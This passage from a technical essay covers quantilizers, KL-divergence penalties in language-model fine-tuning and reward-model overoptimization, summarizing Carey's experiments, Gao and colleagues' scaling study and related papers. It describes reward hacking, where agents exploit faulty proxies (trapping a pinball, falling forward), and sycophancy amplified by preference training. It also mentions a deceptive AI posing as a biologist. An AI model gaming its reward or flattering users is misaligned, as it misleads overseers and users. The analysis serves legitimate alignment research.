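Changing the reference has a similar effect. If developers build a 0.1-quantilizer, train a new model to copy it, and then quantilize that model, three rounds can raise an action's probability to as much as a thousand times its original value. A commenter under Jermyn's post proposes something like this, feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that what counts as fairly good work for the model gradually improves. The commenter doesn't claim to know whether this would be safer than asking directly for exceptional work. Jermyn finds it somewhat better but not very comforting, since small steps could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

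### When useful actions are as rare as harmful ones

A cap restrains all rare actions equally, including the ones developers want. If a brilliant solution has a reference probability of one in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in 10 million chance of choosing it. Making it likely requires a q near one in a billion, which would let an equally rare disaster become just as likely. Jermyn's example is a model that acts like a good person of ordinary ability, which is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

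One suggested fix is to cut off the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom, for example by choosing only from actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles. An answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* agrees that this works if most disasters lie above, say, the 99.99th percentile and the task, such as stacking blocks, needs only a 99th-percentile action. Trimming the top gives up some estimated utility, so it makes sense only if there is reason to think the harm is concentrated there, and Taylor's theorem does not assume any knowledge of where the harm lies.

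Jermyn concludes more generally that quantilizing a generative model (one trained to imitate its data, such as a language model) adds little safety at a given level of power. Greater power comes from picking outputs that are less likely under the reference distribution, which also weakens the safety guarantee. For example, a heavily filtered model might imitate a biologist more capable than any who exists, or a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist.

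He adds that the method takes a lot of compute. A simple implementation draws 1/q outputs and keeps the best. This is best-of-n with n = 1/q, which also keeps every probability ratio at or below n. In Yudkowsky's terms, the gain is about log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, so 100 samples give about 6.6 bits, and 20 bits take about a million samples. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to train a larger model for longer.

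A commenter under the post replies that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the generative model they start from, and that they should be compared with systems that optimize in some other way. To reduce the amount of sampling, the commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that developers do the sampling only once.

Both points can be true. Compared with leaving a language model alone, quantilizing it at q = 0.01 can make rare disasters up to 100 times as likely. But a developer who has already decided to move 4.6 nats from the model could be making them 380,000 times as likely. Taylor hoped to avoid the trade-off through what she called targeted impact, which would limit the quantilizer's impact in one restricted domain without requiring low impact everywhere. Jermyn could not see how this would lead to a different algorithm.

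### Experiments

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxy rewards.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is | reaching the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | how far the robot leans forward | staying up and moving forward | leaned forward and fell over |
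| Video Pinball | game score | score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The reference was recorded human play, with 901 runs for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball. Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared them with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

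The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer on all three tasks. On Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than the imitator, while those with a larger q did about as well as the imitator. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The best results came on Hopper, even though the theory offers a guarantee only for Pinball, since trapping the ball can only reduce the true reward.

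Carey points to two sources of error that the theorems don't account for. The networks were trained on only a sample of the reference's behavior, and they copied it imperfectly. The top 1% of the hopper data is about 38 runs, and the top 1% of the pinball data would be about four games. A network trained on so little data may well do things that no player did, and then the cap no longer holds.

The forum's reference page, *Quantilization*, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Work on language models has since taken up related ideas. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe reference policy to regulate an optimized but untested one. A quantilizer's designer has to choose q, whereas this method uses data from the safe policy to determine how aggressively the new one may act, given the user's declared risk level.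 The paper reports experiments, from natural-language question answering to biomolecular engineering, in which the method could improve performance as well as keep exploration safe.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses a problem much like Taylor's: a reward model may be accurate only for responses typical of the language model. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical responses, which makes them less likely to be chosen but does not cap the ratio by which their probability may rise.

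*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer kind of selection on models that turn images and instructions into actions. The system drew 75 candidate actions and picked one at random, favoring those with higher scores. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised that by eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best on every measure. Any rule that picks one of 75 samples can make an action at most 75 times as likely as it was under the original model, however sharply the rule favors the top score. Overestimated scores therefore misled the sharper settings even though no action's probability rose more than 75-fold.

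## The KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning: divergence as the cost

A quantilizer puts a hard limit on how far an action's probability may rise. Developers of language models usually penalize the rise instead, by subtracting from the reward an amount proportional to the model's KL divergence from a reference policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a reward model to predict the choices. They then trained GPT-2 to score highly on the reward model while staying close to its starting point.

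### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward for a response y. The aim of training is to maximize

J(π) = (average reward of π's responses) − β · KL(π‖ref)

The KL penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward that each nat of divergence costs. KL divergence is itself an average over π's responses, so J is also the average of a net reward:

r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ref(y) )

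A response loses reward if π makes it more likely than the reference does, and gains some if π makes it less likely.

To find the policy with the highest J, multiply each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z = Σ ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln( π*(y)/ref(y) ) + β · ln Z. Putting that into the net reward cancels ref(y) and leaves

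J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β · ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so π* is the one best policy.

Z drops out when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = ref(y₁)/ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

With β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^10, or about 22,000.

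The formula can also be solved for the reward. If a model is optimal for some reward, the reward of a response equals β times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Lambert shows how direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method since 2023, uses this fact to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

### A price per nat

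In the earlier question with four answers, the reference gives C a probability of 0.0001. If the reward model gives C one point and the other answers none, the best policy depends heavily on β.

| β | Probability of C | KL (nats) | Charge (points of reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | 9.2 | 0.46 |

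Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 changes C from a rare answer to the usual one. C becomes the usual answer roughly when its lead in reward exceeds β times its surprisal of 9.2 nats. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response needs a lead of 1.4 points to become as likely as all the others combined. Kwa and colleagues found a string with a surprisal of 1,340 nats, which would need a lead of 134 points. A reward model with heavy-tailed errors might produce a lead that large, as a later section explains. The probability of D stays at zero whatever its reward, because the reference never produces it.

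At the optimum, every response that the reference can produce has the same net reward, β · ln Z, and no further shift of probability would raise the average. With β = 0.1, this net reward is 0.116 points. C has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.884. A and B have a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.116, which is negative because they are less likely than under the reference.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler's team rescaled their reward to have a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses, so one point was one standard deviation. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by 1 − β, so a coefficient of 0.1 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.11 points of unscaled reward per nat of divergence. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference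 Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

### Keeping the reward model on familiar ground

The most common reason for the KL penalty is that reward models make mistakes, and probably worse ones on unfamiliar text. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model mostly on responses from the reference policy. As the trained policy moves away from the reference, the reward model has to score text that is less like its training data. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the policy can then drift towards gibberish that the reward model rates highly.

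Some developers have turned this into a rule of thumb. For *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), researchers trained a model to write in several styles at once and discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats. In their experience, higher divergence came with repetitive text that exploited the reward, but they did not test the threshold in a controlled experiment.

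KL divergence is only a rough guide to where a reward model fails. A policy that narrows to the reference's most common answer incurs a penalty, even though that answer appears many times in the reward model's training data. A response that the reward model badly overrates adds little to the penalty if the policy produces it only occasionally.

A more direct remedy is to keep the reward model up to date. Ziegler's team collected new human judgments of the policy's current outputs throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. For the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, the extra work made no clear difference. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little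 compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence, as the next section discusses.

### Fluency and variety

In the style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation. They relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty helped define the task. As they let the policy move further from the reference, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

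Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that something like the KL penalty would be necessary even with a flawless reward. Without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, or to several if they tie. Even if that text is the best one, few people would want a model that writes nothing else. The paper calls this distribution collapse and cites earlier reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, story writing and code generation.

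How well the KL penalty keeps a model from always giving the same response depends on the penalty's coefficient, β. If the reference gives 1,000 different stories with equal probability in response to a prompt, a model that always writes the same one has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The penalty is then 0.69 points at β = 0.1 and 0.007 points at β = 0.001. If the reward model rates one story higher than the rest by more than this penalty, the best policy writes that story more than half the time.

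Fine-tuning is more likely to preserve variety when many answers earn exactly the same reward, as when a program checks only whether an answer is correct. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for all correct answers, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, illustrate this with 100 possible actions, half of which are rewarded and fall into two separate groups. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With any positive β, the policy kept both groups of rewarded actions.

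In a harder test, the same researchers trained a small language model to find paths through a graph, where several routes were correct but some were shorter. GRPO with a KL penalty still produced a fairly narrow range of routes, and adding a separate reward for diversity widened it considerably. A real training run samples only a few responses per prompt and usually stops before the optimum, so it may not keep as much variety as the formula implies.

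### Steadier training

Developers also hope that the penalty will steady training, but it can have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual training algorithm, with and without a penalty whose coefficient adjusted itself. Without the penalty, PPO reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but with a much larger divergence. With the penalty, the reward began to fall partway through training, because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. The reward was the reward model's score, so a higher reward doesn't show that the text was better. The fall may also have been due more to the self-adjusting coefficient than to the penalty itself.

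PPO and GRPO also steady training through clipping, which limits the change in each update. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others on an open training system for reasoning models, explains the usual setting. Once an update has raised a token's probability by 20%, the algorithm gives no further reward for raising it. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach about 0.012. But the next update starts from 0.012, and 25 such updates could bring the token to 0.95. A KL penalty with a fixed reference penalizes the distance that builds up over many updates, which clipping does not.

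### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The solution π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a belief after seeing evidence is proportional to the belief beforehand times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. At β = 0.1, a one-point lead in reward counts about as strongly as 14 heads in a row would as evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.

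On this reading, the KL penalty needs no separate justification, because it turns reward maximization into an attempt to match the posterior, π*. The formula J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*) shows this, since raising J means reducing the divergence from π*. Statisticians call this approach variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was already known from research on control as inference.

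The reading also covers absolute rules. Suppose a chatbot must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. The posterior is the reference with all cursing responses removed and the others scaled up. If the reference curses in 2% of its responses, the divergence is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. Discarding each response that curses and drawing another gives the same distribution without any training.

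Korbak's team supports this reading with two observations. Maximizing reward without a divergence penalty degrades the text, and methods other than reinforcement learning that minimize a divergence from a target distribution perform about as well as the standard recipe. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the recipe's success. This is good evidence that training needs a whole distribution as its target, but it doesn't show that ref · exp(r/β) is the right one.

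The right strength for the KL penalty depends on whether the reward should count as evidence, and how strongly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a weak penalty amounts to taking the reward almost as absolute truth, while a strong one makes the update modest. Korbak's team acknowledges that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. The reference is also an odd prior because it describes what a model tends to write, not what its developers believe a good response looks like.

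### What the charge misses

The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it can be largest for harmless changes. Suppose fine-tuning leads a model to open every answer with a greeting that the reference uses once in 1,000 answers. This adds 6.9 nats per answer to the divergence. If answer C in the earlier medical example is a lethal dose, Policy 2 adds only 0.036 nats by giving it 1% of the time. The penalty for the greeting is about 190 times as large, and only the reward can correct the imbalance.

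The KL penalty doesn't discourage a model from keeping the reference's faults, and it only weakly discourages amplifying them. Lambert lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a well-known side effect of training on human preferences. If the reference flatters users in 30% of its answers, a model that does the same incurs no penalty. If the reward model also scores flattering answers 0.2 points higher, the best policy at β = 0.1 flatters users 76% of the time. Its divergence from the reference is only 0.45 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.045 points. The penalty is much more effective at limiting behavior that is rare in the reference.

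As with Policy 1, the penalty also increases when the policy loses variety, even if no single response is unusual. KL is the average surprisal of π's outputs under the reference (the cross-entropy, H(π, ref)) minus π's entropy, H(π). A policy can lower its KL by producing text that is more probable under the reference or by varying its responses more, and the same coefficient weights both terms.

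Slocum and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with the usual values of the KL penalty coefficient, β, nearly eliminates minority views. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% another, and the reference model finds both equally likely. A standard reward model scores the popular answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. At β = 0.1, the odds of the popular answer become 4^10, or about a million to one, so the fine-tuned model gives it 99.9999% of the time. At β = 1, the model would match the 80/20 split, but a one-point increase in reward would multiply a response's odds by only 2.7.

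They blame the KL penalty for this loss of variety. The formula points more precisely to a low β, since without any penalty the best policy would give the popular answer every time. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, prices the two parts separately:

(average reward) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, ref)

The best policy is then proportional to ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α ). Setting α = β recovers the ordinary penalty. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the model matches the 80/20 split.

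However, the exponent β/α also flattens the reference, so a high α weakens the reference's protection against strange outputs. With the same settings, a response that is a million times less likely than an equally good one under the reference ends up only four times less likely. Slocum's team found that quality begins to fall at high settings and that intermediate settings worked best. They add that exaggerating the majority view somewhat can be useful if the disagreement among raters is mostly noise.

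In one experiment, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO training, it often gave the doctor the same name. Sampling each token more randomly made the stories more varied but also produced non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α set to twice β produced similar variety with much less damage to the text. In other tests, models trained this way solved more hard mathematics problems when given many attempts.

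### Computing the charge from samples

The log-ratio estimate described earlier needs no extra samples during training, because the policy is already generating responses. As Lambert explains, the developer only has to run each response through both the current model and a frozen copy of the reference.

A single log-ratio is often negative. GRPO therefore uses another estimate, which developers call k3 and which *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, writes out as

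ref(y)/π(y) − ln( ref(y)/π(y) ) − 1

This estimate is never negative. The average of ref(y)/π(y) over π's outputs is 1, so the added terms cancel on average and don't bias the estimate. A simpler alternative, k2, is half the square of the log-ratio. Policy 2 from the earlier example, which answers C 1% of the time, shows how the estimates differ.

| Estimate | Value when the answer is C | Value when it is A or B | Average |
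|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 4.61 | −0.00995 | 0.036 |
| k3 | 3.62 | 0.00005 | 0.036 |
| k2 | 10.60 | 0.00005 | 0.106 |

k2 averages nearly three times the true divergence. But training depends on the slope of the penalty, and *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) cites a proof that k2 gives the correct slope on average. With any of the three estimators, a small sample that contains no C still gives an estimate close to zero.

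Developers also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. In early work, they subtracted it from the reward. For reasoning models, they often add it directly to the training loss, which Huang's team says avoids penalizing long responses.

Ziegler's team faced another practical problem. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, such as 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, and let β adjust itself:

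error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the divergence is 12 nats and the target is 8, the limit reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles after 35 updates. The developer effectively chooses the amount of divergence and lets β adjust. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the same rule, and *PowerGenie* (2026) uses a similar one for a model that designs power-converter circuits.

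### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert says most implementations of training on human feedback use a KL penalty against a reference to restrain it. Many developers have dropped the penalty for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. He attributes the change to longer training runs, rewards that are harder to exploit, and the further exploration a model can do without the penalty.

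*DAPO* was an influential early example of training without the KL penalty. Its stated reason is that a reasoning model's distribution can move far from the initial model during training, so the restriction is unnecessary. This argument is weak on its own, because the penalty was meant to discourage such movement. It is stronger when the reward comes from a rule, as it does in *DAPO*, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. There is then no reward model to become unreliable on unfamiliar text.

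The system scored 50% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 47% for an earlier model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. *DAPO* reports how much each of its main techniques added to the score but gives no figure for removing the KL term. Its developers did find that responses became nearly identical in their first runs, so they let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise by up to 28% per update instead of the usual 20%.

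Later papers often follow this recipe, including *UloRL* (2025), on very long outputs, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). *DeepTool* still includes the KL term in its formula but lists its coefficient as 0.0. However, *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) still subtracted a KL penalty when training a small DeepSeek model with a reward based only on correctness.

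Other developers keep the KL term but change the reference during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning in which the coefficient was only 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. By the formula for π*, if a round of training reaches its optimum, the new reference is proportional to ref · exp(r/β). A second round with the same reward then leads to a policy proportional to ref · exp(2r/β), the same result as a single round with half the coefficient. In general, k complete rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. Real rounds stop short of the optimum, so the effect is smaller, but repeated resets still greatly weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model.

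A model may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that training begins at the base model and rarely runs to completion. Lambert also summarizes a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that reinforcement learning tends to reach the solutions to a new task nearest to the original model in KL divergence. They measured KL(ref‖π), the opposite direction to the usual penalty. Across several training methods, the loss of older skills closely tracked this divergence, with an R² of 0.96, which gives developers a reason to monitor it even if they don't penalize it.

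Rule-based rewards have not entirely removed the need to restrain the policy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with the DAPO algorithm. Its accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but its score on AIME 2024 eventually fell. They went back to the model's best checkpoint, made it the reference, and continued training with different penalties.

With coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the decline still came, but later. With 1.0, the model remained stable but stopped improving. With the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly, according to a footnote. The base model was by then much weaker than the policy, so the penalty presumably pulled the policy back towards worse answers.

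They attribute the failure at ordinary coefficients to the direction of the divergence. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖ref), but KL(ref‖π), which measures what the policy has stopped doing, fell much more slowly. The policy could settle on a few shortcuts that the reference sometimes used and lose other methods that would have worked on new problems. The size of the penalty fits this explanation. Abandoning half of the reference's range adds at least 0.69 nats of KL(π‖ref), or a penalty of 0.07 points at β = 0.1, while a correct answer to a training problem earns a full point. However, the evidence comes from one model and one competition, and the shortcuts might have earned less reward with a different mix of training problems.

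Their own method, ARMOR, drops the penalty and uses the reference as a source of examples. For each problem, it adds one correct answer drawn from the reference to the current model's answers, and it trains a mixture of the two policies. In their tests on this model and on Qwen3-8B-Base, scores kept improving in longer runs.

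## OpenAI's overoptimization study: KL divergence as a measure of optimization

Besides penalizing KL divergence, many developers use it to measure how much they have optimized a model, and plot their results against it. Much of this practice goes back to an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as the model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Quality first rose and later fell, which they called overoptimization. KL divergence predicted the rise and fall well for each method they tried, but it could not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

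### A large reward model in place of people

Human judgments are expensive, and detecting small differences in quality requires many of them. The researchers therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

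The reference was a GPT-3 model, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, that the researchers had fine-tuned on human examples of following instructions. They optimized it against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n responses and leaves the model unchanged. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model itself in many small updates. They used PPO without a KL penalty in all but one set of runs. They set the reference's average reward to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

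One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55.

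The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it was imperfect too. The study measures the gap between two reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. They also note that results for single questions are much less regular than averages over many.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues did not have to estimate the divergence of best-of-n from samples, because they used a formula from earlier work:

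KL(best-of-n‖ref) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible responses by proxy reward. Let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the reference is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n draws lands at u with density n · u^(n−1), which is therefore also the probability ratio. The average logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u), and the average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n.

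For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, it gives 11.002 − 1.000, or 10 nats. Sixty times as much sampling adds only about 4 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses per prompt. The ratio is at most n, as it is for a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but the divergence can be almost one nat lower than the quantilizer's.

Within best-of-n, KL divergence is a fair measure of optimization. By Yudkowsky's measure, with outcomes ranked by the proxy, taking the best of n draws amounts to roughly ln n nats of optimization. This is about one nat more than the KL divergence, so a developer who knows either number can calculate the other.

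The derivation assumes that the n draws almost never include the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the reference gives one of two answers with equal probability. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

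They also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. If no response is more likely than one in a billion, the formula is correct to within 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. Long answers often meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami's team found the formula had a large error even at n = 20.

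### Why gold reward rises and then falls

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

They fitted the constants a and b separately for each method, and the values can vary with the proxy. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve correctly predicted the later results. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably doesn't hold near that point.

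The square root appears because the KL divergence of a small shift grows with the square of the shift. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed, raising the average by s standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least s²/2 nats, so 2 nats allow an increase of at most 2 standard deviations and 8 nats at most 4. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a limit of this form for any way of choosing responses, given normally distributed rewards.

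The terms with b describe the loss from optimizing an imperfect proxy. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations at 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats. Whatever the constants, the best-of-n gain falls to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning gain does so at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of its own peak.

Gold reward rises at first because the proxy is roughly accurate for ordinary responses. Even then, part of the gain in proxy reward isn't matched by a gain in gold reward, because selecting for high proxy scores also favors responses that the proxy scores too high. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response's gold reward is on average only half as far above its mean as the proxy reward is.

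Noise of this kind can't explain the fall, because a response with a higher proxy reward would still be better on average. Either the noise has a different distribution, which a later section discusses, or the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference distribution. Gao's team favor the second explanation. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

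Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization, and b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. The gold reward of a policy with 6 billion parameters started higher and rose less than the smaller policy's, but it peaked at almost the same KL. Regularities like these make KL useful to a developer who uses only one optimization method.

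### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at the same KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and its gold reward started to decline at a much higher KL. At equal KL, a best-of-n policy might therefore be past its peak while a PPO policy was still improving. The best-of-n formula can only overstate the KL of best-of-n, so the true gap between the methods is at least as large as the one Gao and colleagues reported.

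The study's explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while each PPO update starts from the policy the previous update produced. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

They conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare how much optimization different methods apply, for two reasons. One is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The greeting in the earlier example adds 6.9 nats to every answer, but it might not change either the proxy reward or the gold reward. PPO without a KL penalty isn't penalized for such changes, which may be why its KL was so high.

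The other reason is that a small, targeted change can transform a policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence. Suppose a model writes a report on each loan application and then approves or rejects it, and the reference approves half of them regardless of the report. A policy that writes the same reports but approves every application has a divergence from the reference of only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per application.

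KL can be misleading even when comparing two methods that only select from the same model's responses. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method that keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score. If ties are negligible, the best of four responses beats a single response from the reference 80% of the time, with a KL of 0.64 nats. The threshold method reaches 80% by accepting only the top 40% of responses, which is the same as quantilizing with q = 0.4, and its KL is 0.92 nats. Both methods do equally well by the score, but the threshold method's KL is about 44% larger.

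Gao's team also tried the proxy reward as a measure of optimization, since both methods directly increase it. The two methods looked much more alike on this scale. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it then reached a higher peak. However, the proxy reward has no natural unit, and the researchers had to adjust the scores of their different proxies before comparing them.

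### The KL penalty as early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled at a lower KL. But at any given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. By this measure, the penalty had the same effect as stopping an unpenalized run early.

The penalty raised the *proxy* reward at a given KL. The theory predicts this, because the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward that its divergence allows. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. Since the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

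They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL indirectly, and the researchers did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Lambert writes instead that a higher explicit penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may need more steps to reach that KL. Gao's runs cannot rule this out because they used only one combination of policy and proxy size.

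### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO, have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found a similar rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human one.

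As KL divergence increased, performance rose and then declined. With loose constraints, models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model reached high divergences and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

The OpenAI curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which formula is right. *RePO* (2025), which describes a method that needs no reference model, replaces KL with the average margin between the model's implicit rewards for preferred and rejected responses, and reports that the reinforcement learning curve still fits.

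Rafailov's team also measured how well a response's length predicted the log-ratio between the new policy and the reference. Length predicted it better in smaller models, and in models of every size under a tighter KL budget. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns simple features first, such as a preference for long answers. If so, a low KL can be misleading, because the policy may have learned little beyond a crude shortcut.

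### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues also considered retraining the reward model as the policy changes, as Ziegler's team had done. Gao's team calculated from its curve that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would increase the final gold reward by b · d · ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the values of d add up across rounds. Going from three rounds to four would then add less than half as much as going from one to two.

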